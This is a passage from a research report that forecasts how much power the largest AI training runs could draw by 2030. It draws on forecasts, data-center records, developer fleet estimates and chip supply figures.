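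The study estimates that a single campus could feasibly supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030. A run spread across several sites could draw 2 to 45 GW, with a central estimate of about 8 GW. US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 percent a year. Other computing would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The central estimate assumes that the largest developer controls a third of the AI capacity and gives 80 percent of its share to one run.

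The assumption about AI's total capacity now looks low. In 2025 EPRI projected more than 50 GW of AI data centers in the United States by 2030, and applying the same shares to 50 GW would give a 13 GW run. The assumption that one run gets 80 percent of a developer's capacity is much more questionable. The 8 GW figure is also only what a developer could assemble, and Epoch AI did not try to predict whether any developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

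### A forecast for clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the power of the largest cluster on a single campus, whether or not it is used for a single training run. The paper collects data on 500 clusters built since 2019 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The power of these leading clusters doubled about every 13 months. If growth continued at that pace from the 300 MW of xAI's Colossus in Memphis in March 2025, the largest cluster would draw 1 GW in June 2027, 2 GW in June 2028 and 9 GW in June 2030.

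The 9 GW figure is imprecise. The confidence interval for yearly power growth runs from a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, which gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW after five and a quarter years. The data also cover only 10 to 20 percent of the computing capacity that existed. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the trend can hold on one campus. They consider 2 GW in 2028 likely to be feasible, but expect a 9 GW site to face severe problems with permits and equipment, which may push developers to spread runs over several locations.

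A forecast for clusters puts an upper limit on single-site runs, but the largest run may be well below it. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned cluster could compute about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. At that ratio, if the largest cluster drew 9 GW in 2030, the largest run would draw only 0.9 GW.

That would be too pessimistic, because much of the gap in computing speed doesn't reflect a difference in power. The comparison rates each cluster at the fastest number format its chips support, even if the runs used slower 16-bit numbers. For Grok 3, the same method gives a gap of about a factor of four. A factor of two comes from the number format, and another factor of two comes from the expansion of Colossus from 100,000 chips to 200,000. Only the expansion added power that was available for other work. With a 9 GW cluster, the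 largest run could therefore draw anywhere from about 1 GW to 9 GW.

### Anthropic's projections

Developers' forecasts are useful in a different way because developers know their own plans. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) projected that a single frontier model would require networked clusters drawing about 5 GW by 2027. Reaching that level by the end of 2027 from Grok 3's 150 MW would have required run power to more than triple each year. EPRI noted that this was much faster than the historical trend and that Anthropic had given no concrete plan for such a cluster.

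Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gave a later date. It anticipates 2 GW for a single run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, provided that the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential". Reaching either figure by the end of its year, starting from 150 MW, would require power to grow about 2.4-fold a year, well within EPRI's range. In a later, undated statement on electricity prices, Anthropic wrote that training one frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power", without giving a number or a year.

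Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize high figures. In its March submission, it asked the government to set a target of 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027, and in its July report it argued for faster permits and grid connections. A forecast of very large runs supports both requests. The projections are good evidence that in 2025 a leading developer wanted multi-gigawatt runs, but weaker evidence about when they will happen.

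The table below puts the forecasts side by side.

| Forecast | What it describes | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | One run, if computation stays on trend | 6 GW | 2030 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | The most that one developer could give to a run | 2 to 45 GW | 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | One run | 5 GW | 2027 |
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | The largest cluster | 9 GW | June 2030 |
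| Anthropic, July 2025 | One run | 2 GW, then 5 GW | 2027, then 2028 |
| EPRI, August 2025 | One run | 4 to 16 GW | Start of 2030 |

These forecasts are not independent. Epoch AI's researchers worked on three of the four studies behind them, using much the same data on models and chips, and Anthropic cited outside forecasts in support of its own. Their agreement on several gigawatts by 2030 should therefore count for less than agreement between separate teams would.

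### The record at the end of 2026

EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run will draw 400 to 700 MW at the start of 2027. The published record is still 110 to 150 MW, and even Grok 4, which may have drawn 340 MW, falls below that range.

The gap exists partly because outsiders usually learn about a run only when the developer releases the model, several months after training began. For a run in progress in mid-2026, the same growth rates give 0.26 to 0.4 GW, and Grok 4 may already have drawn that much a year earlier.

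Records also come in jumps. The highest published figure stayed around 20 MW for the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, then rose at least fivefold with Grok 3 within seven months. Almost two years without a higher published figure is consistent with either continued growth or a slowdown.

Some evidence suggests that growth in training runs is slowing. According to Transformer, GPT-5 reversed the pattern in which each GPT model was far larger than the last. If OpenAI had kept to that pattern, pretraining GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's total. Such a run would draw about 0.2 GW on GB200 racks over 100 days, or about 0.36 GW on H100s under the conditions assumed for Grok 3. Epoch AI reports, based on OpenAI's own disclosures, that the company's whole fleet had reached 0.6 GW by the end of 2024. OpenAI could therefore probably have powered the larger run in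 2025, but it chose a smaller one.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 4.2-fold in the white paper. With fivefold growth in the formula and the other inputs unchanged, power would grow about 3.1-fold a year and reach 21 GW at the start of 2030. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's total implies a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, which would take 1 GW of GB200 racks for 100 days, or 0.5 GW for 200 days. No known run is close to that size, so the higher estimate is as much a reason to be cautious about extrapolating as it is to raise the forecast.

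### Sites are ahead of the forecasts

The forecast for clusters has been more accurate. The trend that Pilz and colleagues found implies that the largest cluster would have a power capacity of about 0.9 GW in November 2026. Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle had reached roughly 1.2 GW of facility power by then, about six months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024.

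Known plans for the next two years fall short of that pace. Doubling every ten months from 1.2 GW would produce a site of 6 to 7 GW by the end of 2028. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have at most about half that capacity. Companies may announce larger sites or link several sites for one run.

Developers could nevertheless have powered a run in EPRI's range of 0.4 to 0.7 GW during 2026. Such a run would have taken about a fifth to just over a third of OpenAI's fleet, which had grown to 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle alone could supply more power than the run would need. Developers have not disclosed whether they trained a model at that scale.

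Rumors give some information about run power, but they are hard to use. R&D World repeated leaked claims that xAI would train Grok 5 on Colossus 2 with more than 200,000 GPUs drawing about 1 GW. At 1,200 watts per GPU plus the overheads of a GB200 facility, 200,000 GPUs would draw only about 0.6 GW. The 1 GW may be the power of the whole site, or the run may use far more than 200,000 GPUs. Even 0.6 GW would fall within EPRI's range for the start of 2027, so confirmation from xAI would be strong evidence that run power is still on trend.

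Anthropic's original projection of a 5 GW training run in 2027 looks almost certain to be too early. Such a run would need more than four campuses the size of New Carlisle, all working on one model within 13 months. The revised projection of 2 GW in 2027 would need fewer than two, which is possible but leaves little room for delay.

How fast run power has to grow from here depends on the current record, which is uncertain. The table below gives the yearly growth needed to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030.

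| Largest run at the end of 2026 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 0.15 GW, EPRI's figure for Grok 3 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.34 GW, Grok 4 if it used the whole Memphis site | 1.7-fold |
| 0.54 GW, EPRI's median growth rate | 1.5-fold |
| 1 GW, the rumored power for Grok 5 | 1.3-fold |

If the published record is accurate, the power of the largest run has to grow almost as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025, and from a much larger base, to reach 3 GW by 2030. If the largest run has already reached half a gigawatt, growth of 50 percent a year is enough. EPRI expects the power of AI data centers as a whole to grow by 60 to 70 percent a year, so a 3 GW run would be possible even if developers gave their largest model a shrinking share of their power.

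## How much of a site or a company's computing one run uses

Developers' sites and total computing capacity have grown quickly, but outsiders know little about how developers divide that capacity among large training runs, smaller experiments and paying users. Much of the uncertainty about whether one run could draw 3 GW comes from not knowing this division.

### Records for a single site

In August 2024 the most powerful AI data center was Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW of IT power. Larger sites or expansions broke the record five times over the next two years, and in September 2026 xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis held it with an estimated 946 MW. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to these six records that rises 2.3-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling about every ten months. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus took the lead in October.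 By late November Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW, or 1.5 to 1.7 GW of facility power.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic. It found that the record for one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives about 1.4, so computing per watt at the leading sites rises roughly 40 percent a year. That matches the faster of the two trends in chip efficiency.

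The table lists the sites that Epoch AI expected to set the next records in power or computing. The dates and sizes come from analyses it published between June and September 2026.

| Expected date | Site | User | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, expanded | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight | Google DeepMind | – | 2.0 million |
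| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | Unknown | – | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion | Meta | 1,676 MW | 3.7 million |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle, expanded | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | – |

Hyperion would have less power than the expanded New Carlisle, but Epoch AI expects Hyperion's chips to be much more efficient, which would give it more than twice the computing. A developer that wants the most capable model would prefer Hyperion, so the site with the most power in 2028 may not be the best one for training.

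### Extending the site trend to 2030

The record for IT power at a single site can't plausibly keep growing 2.3-fold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest site would have about 18 GW at the start of 2030 and 40 GW at the end. EPRI projects a little over 100 GW of AI data centers worldwide by 2030, and Epoch AI's 2024 study put the feasible size of one campus at 1 to 5 GW.

Companies' plans fall behind the trend by 2028. The expansion of Colossus 2 in early 2027 would roughly keep up with it, but the three record sites planned for 2028 have only about half the power needed to stay on it. When Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the past and planned records together, growth after the bend was only 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. The trend is based on six past records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. Given possible errors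 in the estimated dates and sizes, past growth could have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

Even at the slower growth rate, the record for a single site would rise from Fairwater's 2.7 GW of facility power in May 2028 to more than 3 GW that August and almost 8 GW by the end of 2030. Growth of only about 4 percent a year would be enough to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030.

Developers also still have time to start new sites. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Work at Colossus 2 began in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by that October and 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which uses satellite images and company filings. A campus that matters for 2030 might therefore not break ground until 2028.

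Announcements are much weaker evidence than construction. Uptime Institute expects companies to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. If five proposals for 3 GW campuses each had an independent one-in-four chance of reaching full size, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 percent. But the chances are linked, because a shortage of money or chips would hurt all five. The sites in the table are more likely than mere proposals to reach their planned capacity, since Epoch AI only includes projects that have started construction.

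### One site, several users

A single training run may not use all of Colossus 2's computing. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, describes the site's data centers as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing. The filing's glossary defines an AI training cluster as a system for "training and running" models, so the phrase could also describe a site that spends much of its time answering users' questions, not just one used to train a single model.

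SpaceX also shares Colossus 2 with other companies. SpaceX says in the original filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it is training Grok 5 there and has agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus 2 and the older Colossus site to Anthropic. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, also uses Colossus 2.

In April 2026 the site had about 220,000 GPUs and 490 MW of IT power, or at most 0.7 GW with cooling and losses, so Grok 5's training could not have drawn more than that at the time. If Grok 5 trained on more than 200,000 GPUs, as the leak claimed it would, it would have needed nearly the whole site. By mid-June the site had almost doubled, but Anthropic had started to use part of it. SpaceX hasn't disclosed how it divides the chips.

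The rental agreement is also evidence that SpaceX values the income more than using the chips for a larger run of its own. However, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could use the whole site for one model within a few months.

### The power of whole companies

A developer can spread a run over several sites, so the power of its whole fleet matters more than that of its largest campus. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its fleet's power over time. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 percent chance that these figures describe IT power. If so, facility power at the end of 2025 was between 2.3 and 2.7 GW.

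To convert the power into computing, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing by the typical hourly price of a GPU and got 1.64 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by as much as a quarter.

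The other developers' computing is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and outsiders have to guess how the companies divide them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of computing for the end of 2025. The power figures for Google DeepMind and Meta come from dividing their computing by the efficiency of Google's and Nvidia's chips, and xAI's figure is the combined power of its two Memphis sites.

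| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | about 1.6 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | about 1.1 GW |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | about 0.6 GW |

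At the end of 2025, no developer on the list could have powered a 3 GW run, even if it had stopped all its other computing. This has probably changed during 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its fleet would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, somewhat slower than before.

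Spending is broadly consistent with rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, when its fleet averaged about 1.1 GW, so a gigawatt cost it about $14.5 billion a year. It plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, which at the same price would pay for an average of 3.4 GW. A fleet that grew at a steady rate from 1.9 to 5.5 GW over the year would have about the same average. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At OpenAI's price, it would have had 2.8 GW in that quarter, but it may have had more because the Amazon and Google chips it uses are probably cheaper.

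Growth this fast depends on taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers together probably used less than half of all operating AI computing, and OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. If two companies together held 20 percent and grew a third faster than the world total, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip makers and data center builders expand. Epoch AI therefore expects either a slowdown in the leading developers' growth within a few years or a much larger world industry. A forecast for 2030 can't simply continue OpenAI's tripling, which would give it more than 400 GW.

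### Where the computing goes

Developers use their chips to run finished models for users (inference) and for research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training runs that produce released models, but also running small trials, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024. Only about $0.5 billion went to the final runs of released models, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They looked for the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Because these companies publish most of their models, outsiders can estimate how many FLOP each final run took. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by dividing its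 FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They drew utilization, price and any unknown FLOP counts at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimate varied.

Final training runs took 9.6 percent of R&D spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with an interval of 6 to 24 percent. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ widely in size and market, and all of them spent most of their R&D money on things other than final runs.

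These shares don't directly give the largest run's power. They cover all of a company's final runs in a year, so the largest run's share was smaller. But they count unreleased models as other R&D, whereas a 3 GW run would count for this report's question even if the developer never released the model. The shares are also of spending, and because experiments leave chips idle more often, final runs probably perform a larger share of the FLOP.

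Inference also uses a large share of a company's computing. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to inference. If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they took about 5 percent of all its computing. In 2024, they took about 7 percent of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on computing.

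### The share of a year and the share during a run

A run that uses 5 percent of a year's computing takes much more than 5 percent of the fleet while it lasts, because it packs the work into a few months. For a fleet of constant size,

share during the run = share of the year's computing × 12 / months of training

A developer that uses 10 percent of its computing for the year to train one model needs 40 percent of its fleet if the training takes three months, and 20 percent if it takes six.

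Fleets have been growing so fast that the share a run uses also depends on when in the year it happens. A run that used ten percent of OpenAI's total computing for 2025 over three months would draw about 0.45 GW. That is three quarters of the fleet OpenAI had in January but less than a quarter of the one it had in December. A developer that waits until late in the year can train the same model with far less disruption to its other work.

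The formula can be checked against 2024. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 0.36 GW that year. If the 7 percent for final runs had all gone to one three-month run, that run would have drawn about 100 MW. The largest model OpenAI trained around then was GPT-4.5. At EPRI's estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, training it on H100s in three months at 40 percent utilization would have taken about 64,000 chips and 96 MW. At Epoch AI's lower FLOP estimate, it would have taken about 30 MW. The top-down method therefore gives a plausible upper limit for the largest run.

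xAI has behaved differently. It trained Grok 3 on most or all of the 100,000 chips in its only large data center at the time. A young company with few users and one big site can give nearly everything to one model. By 2026 xAI was renting much of its capacity to others, so it can no longer serve as a simple example of this strategy.

### A top-down estimate for 2030

Multiplying the power of a developer's fleet by the share used for one run gives an estimate of the run's power that doesn't rely on the growth of past runs. The table uses three possible fleet sizes for the end of 2030. A 12 GW fleet would be about 12 percent of the world capacity that EPRI projects, close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. OpenAI hopes to have roughly 12 GW by the end of 2027. To reach 25 or 40 GW, a developer would have to raise its share of world capacity to about a quarter or two fifths, respectively.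 Starting from 12 GW at the end of 2027, its fleet would have to grow 28 percent a year to reach 25 GW, or 49 percent a year to reach 40 GW.

| Fleet power | Run with 10% of the fleet | Run with 20% | Run with 40% | Share needed for 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GW | 1.2 GW | 2.4 GW | 4.8 GW | 25% |
| 25 GW | 2.5 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW | 12% |
| 40 GW | 4 GW | 8 GW | 16 GW | 7.5% |

The middle column is for a developer that uses 5.5 percent of its computing for the year on final runs, as OpenAI probably did in 2024 and 2025, and puts all of that into one 100-day run. If the largest run gets only half of that computing, or lasts 200 days, the share is 10 percent. The 40 percent column is for a developer that concentrates its computing much more heavily on its largest model.

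These numbers are based on several assumptions. One is that a given share of spending corresponds to the same share of power, although the newest chips do more work per watt and may cost more. Others are that the fleet doesn't grow during the run, that the developer can link enough of its sites to train one model, and that all its chips are suitable for training. Fleet sizes are also assumed to be in facility power, like the 3 GW threshold. If OpenAI's forecast for 2027 describes IT power, its fleet would be 20 to 40 percent larger in facility power.

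The middle case gives a 5 GW run, near the low end of EPRI's forecast. But the assumption about inference could easily change that result. If serving users takes 70 percent of computing by 2030 and final runs still take a tenth of the rest, final runs get 3 percent of the year's total. Used over 100 days, that computing would take up 11 percent of the fleet, or 2.7 GW out of 25 GW, just below the threshold.

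Projected budgets lead to a similar result. *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue. Spending 4x Less*, an article in the newsletter The AI Corner, says OpenAI is heading toward $125 billion a year in training costs by 2030 and Anthropic toward about $30 billion. At $14.5 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's budget would pay for 8.6 GW throughout the year. If 9.6 percent of that budget went to one 100-day run, the run could draw 3.0 GW of IT power, or about 3.6 GW with cooling and losses, which is only slightly above the threshold despite the very large budget. The same calculation for Anthropic gives less than 1 GW. The newsletter is a weak source, and the price of a gigawatt could change a lot by 2030.

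Only one developer has to train at this scale, however, and the first 3 GW run will probably come from a company with an unusually large fleet of chips or an unusual preference for big models. Google is a strong candidate because it owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about three times as many as Google DeepMind used. It could move chips from its cloud business or its older products to one run, although it would have to disappoint customers or delay other work. An estimate based only on a typical developer's share therefore understates the chance of a multi-gigawatt run.

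### Reasons to choose a very large run

Developers have trained ever larger models because the gains can be predicted further ahead than those from most other ways of improving a model. Researchers found that, across many models, errors fall by a regular amount each time training computation is multiplied by a given factor. This pattern is called a scaling law. A developer can measure it on small runs and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it.

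The cost of training also doesn't depend on how many people use the model. At OpenAI's price per gigawatt, a 100-day run with 3 GW of facility power would use about $10 billion of computing, 20 times what OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. But by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If revenue keeps growing, $10 billion for a clearly better model could be an ordinary expense by 2030.

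Developers may also run out of alternatives to larger pretraining runs. Many of the people interviewed or quoted in Transformer's article on why these runs had stopped growing in 2025 thought the pause was temporary. Developers had turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning because it gave similar improvements for much less computation. Epoch AI's researchers expected that the computation for reinforcement learning could keep growing at its existing rate for little more than another year before its cost caught up with that of pretraining. They also expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 came out in 2026, but OpenAI rarely publishes the numbers that would confirm this.

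A shift toward reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make runs smaller. A developer with several gigawatts of inference capacity could use part of it to generate a model's attempts at training problems, without building anything new, and that power would count toward the run. Reassigning inference capacity in this way may be the easiest way for a run to reach 3 GW.

### Competing uses for the chips

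The strongest evidence against very large runs is OpenAI's choice to give GPT-5 less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and probably more. The run would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because users and experiments needed them too.

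The decision depended on how much computing OpenAI had at the time. Its fleet was more than three times as large by the end of that year, so a run of the same size would have taken a much smaller share. But the episode suggests that even a developer committed to scaling won't give half of its fleet to one model for long, which makes the figures in the table's 40 percent column unlikely.

Disappointing results from large runs may also lead developers to spend more on experiments. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Grok 4 took more computation than any other known model, but testers didn't find it clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If experiments reveal a way to get the same result with a third of the computation, every later model benefits. Failed experiments also cost little compared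 with a failed 3 GW run, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure of their methods before committing to a run that large.

Doubling a model's active parameters also doubles the arithmetic for every answer, so a company with a billion users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer. The run could still be large, since longer training takes more computation, but it would require much more data.

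A 3 GW run lasting 100 days on GB200 racks would need almost 500 trillion tokens of data if the developer kept Llama 4 Behemoth's ratio of tokens to parameters. The run would complete about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 270 times as much as Behemoth's. Tokens and active parameters would each increase about 16-fold, tokens from Behemoth's 30 trillion and parameters to 4.7 trillion. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the available data is large enough for this. But a longer 3 GW run on the more efficient chips of 2030 would need more data than that, and the developer might then run short of useful text and have to rely on images, video, artificial data or reinforcement learning to make the run worthwhile.

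Paying users are probably training's strongest competitors for power. Demand was so high in 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had about 7 GW between them in August, if their fleets were growing steadily toward the forecasts for the end of the year. If half of this served users, each gigawatt of inference brought in about $30 billion a year. Diverting 2.5 GW of IT power to training for 100 days could then cost about $20 billion in lost sales, twice the cost of the computing. This is likely an overestimate, because developers would turn away the least valuable uses first and prices may fall by 2030. Even so, a company without enough chips to meet demand has a clear reason to keep its largest run small.

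Developers or governments could also limit the size of training runs because of the risks of more capable models. Regulators already use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight, and a stricter rule could set a maximum. If the maximum were Grok 4's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 100-day run on GB200 racks would draw about 0.1 GW, however large the developer's fleet was.

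## The chips a multi-gigawatt run needs and what they cost

A 4 GW training run, the low end of EPRI's forecast, would need about 1.5 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, or around 0.9 million of the Rubin generation that began shipping in 2026. The whole cluster would cost roughly $180 billion, though one run would use up only about a twentieth of its value.

### Chips per gigawatt

The simplest way to convert gigawatts to chips is to start from the power of a full rack. The server maker Supermicro gives an operating power of 125 to 135 kilowatts for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, which is consistent with the 132 kilowatts in the earlier 10 GW example. In that example, overheads raised the facility power per rack to 196 kilowatts. At that rate, one gigawatt supplies about 5,100 racks, or 367,000 GPUs.

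A Rubin rack also holds 72 GPUs, but it draws 227 kilowatts at its highest setting, according to Nvidia. The same overheads raise that to 337 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supplies only 214,000 GPUs. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* fits 1,152 GPUs into 5 megawatts, or 230,000 per gigawatt, probably because it assumes more efficient cooling.

Google's and Amazon's own chips draw much less power. Epoch AI lists a rated power of 380 watts for Google's TPU v6e and 500 watts for Amazon's Trainium2. A data center needs 2 to 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, which gives the rough counts in the last two rows of the table.

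| Chip | Facility power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | Chips for a 4 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.7 kW | 367,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.3–4.7 kW | 214,000–230,000 | 0.9 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.0–1.25 kW | 0.8–1.0 million | 3.2–4.0 million |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.8–0.95 kW | 1.1–1.3 million | 4.2–5.3 million |

Both companies have been moving to larger chips. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, according to Epoch AI, while the v6e does slightly less than an H100. A run on the newest TPUs would therefore need fewer chips than the table shows.

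Newer chips reduce the count because each one draws more power. A GB200 GPU draws up to 1,200 watts, and a Rubin GPU reportedly draws 2,300. Supermicro gives a Rubin rack's speed for running finished models as 3.6 × 10^18 operations per second, five times the 4-bit speed of a GB200 rack, at 1.7 times the power. That is 2.9 times as much computing per watt, well above the 1.6 to 2 times that past efficiency trends suggested for a late-2026 chip. The gain in training is probably smaller.

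The number of chips a gigawatt can supply also depends on how much power each chip is set to draw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia raised the Rubin GPU's power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to make it faster. The increase adds 36 kilowatts to a rack, and without it a gigawatt could have supplied nearly a fifth more chips. Nvidia also sells software that moves unused power between racks, and says that a site designed for it can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs. Training benefits less from this software than inference does, because training keeps every chip busy at once.

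### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, on which a factory prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced wafers and cuts them into pieces called logic dies. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the chip's high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Other manufacturers build the finished chips into servers and racks.

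The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of supply in 2025, with growth rates from its 2024 study of the limits on scaling.

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Expected yearly growth | Shortage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | 5–20% | Moderate but getting worse |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | 45–60% | Severe, probably through 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month by December | 30–100% | Easing |

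Logic wafers have been the easiest of the three to obtain. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of the advanced supply in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. Chip designers could get more by outbidding the makers of those products. If each Rubin GPU, like the previous generation, joins two dies close to the maximum size of about 850 square millimeters, a wafer has room for around 60 dies, or 30 GPUs. A 4 GW run would then need 30,000 wafers, or 60,000 if half the dies had defects, which is less than 2 percent of a year's supply. But Rubin and chips from Google and AMD all use TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI therefore expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

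Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. A package in 2026 can be about 5.5 times the size of the largest die. Perhaps ten packages of that size fit on one wafer, so 0.9 million Rubin GPUs would use about 90,000 packaging wafers, less than six weeks of output at the December 2025 rate. TSMC planned in 2024 to expand capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would bring it to 104,000–120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If capacity instead grew by 30 percent a year from December 2025, the low end of the 2024 study's range, it would still reach 240,000–280,000 wafers a month by the end of 2030. Chip output will grow more slowly than wafer capacity if packages keep getting larger, and TSMC's plans allow for packages two and a half times as large by 2028.

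High-bandwidth memory has been the scarcest input since 2025. The four designers used nearly all of it in the second half of that year, and all three manufacturers were effectively sold out in 2026. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix. Memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that an Nvidia B300, the chip that preceded Rubin, carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as an H200.

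The memory shortage limits a company's computing more than it limits the size of a run in gigawatts. A Rubin GPU has about as much memory as a B300 but draws much more power, so a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about a fifth less memory than a gigawatt of B300s. A 4 GW run would take about 15 percent of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and a similar share of Nvidia's memory. One developer would struggle to get that many chips at once in 2026. If memory production grew 45 percent a year, it would triple between 2025 and 2028.

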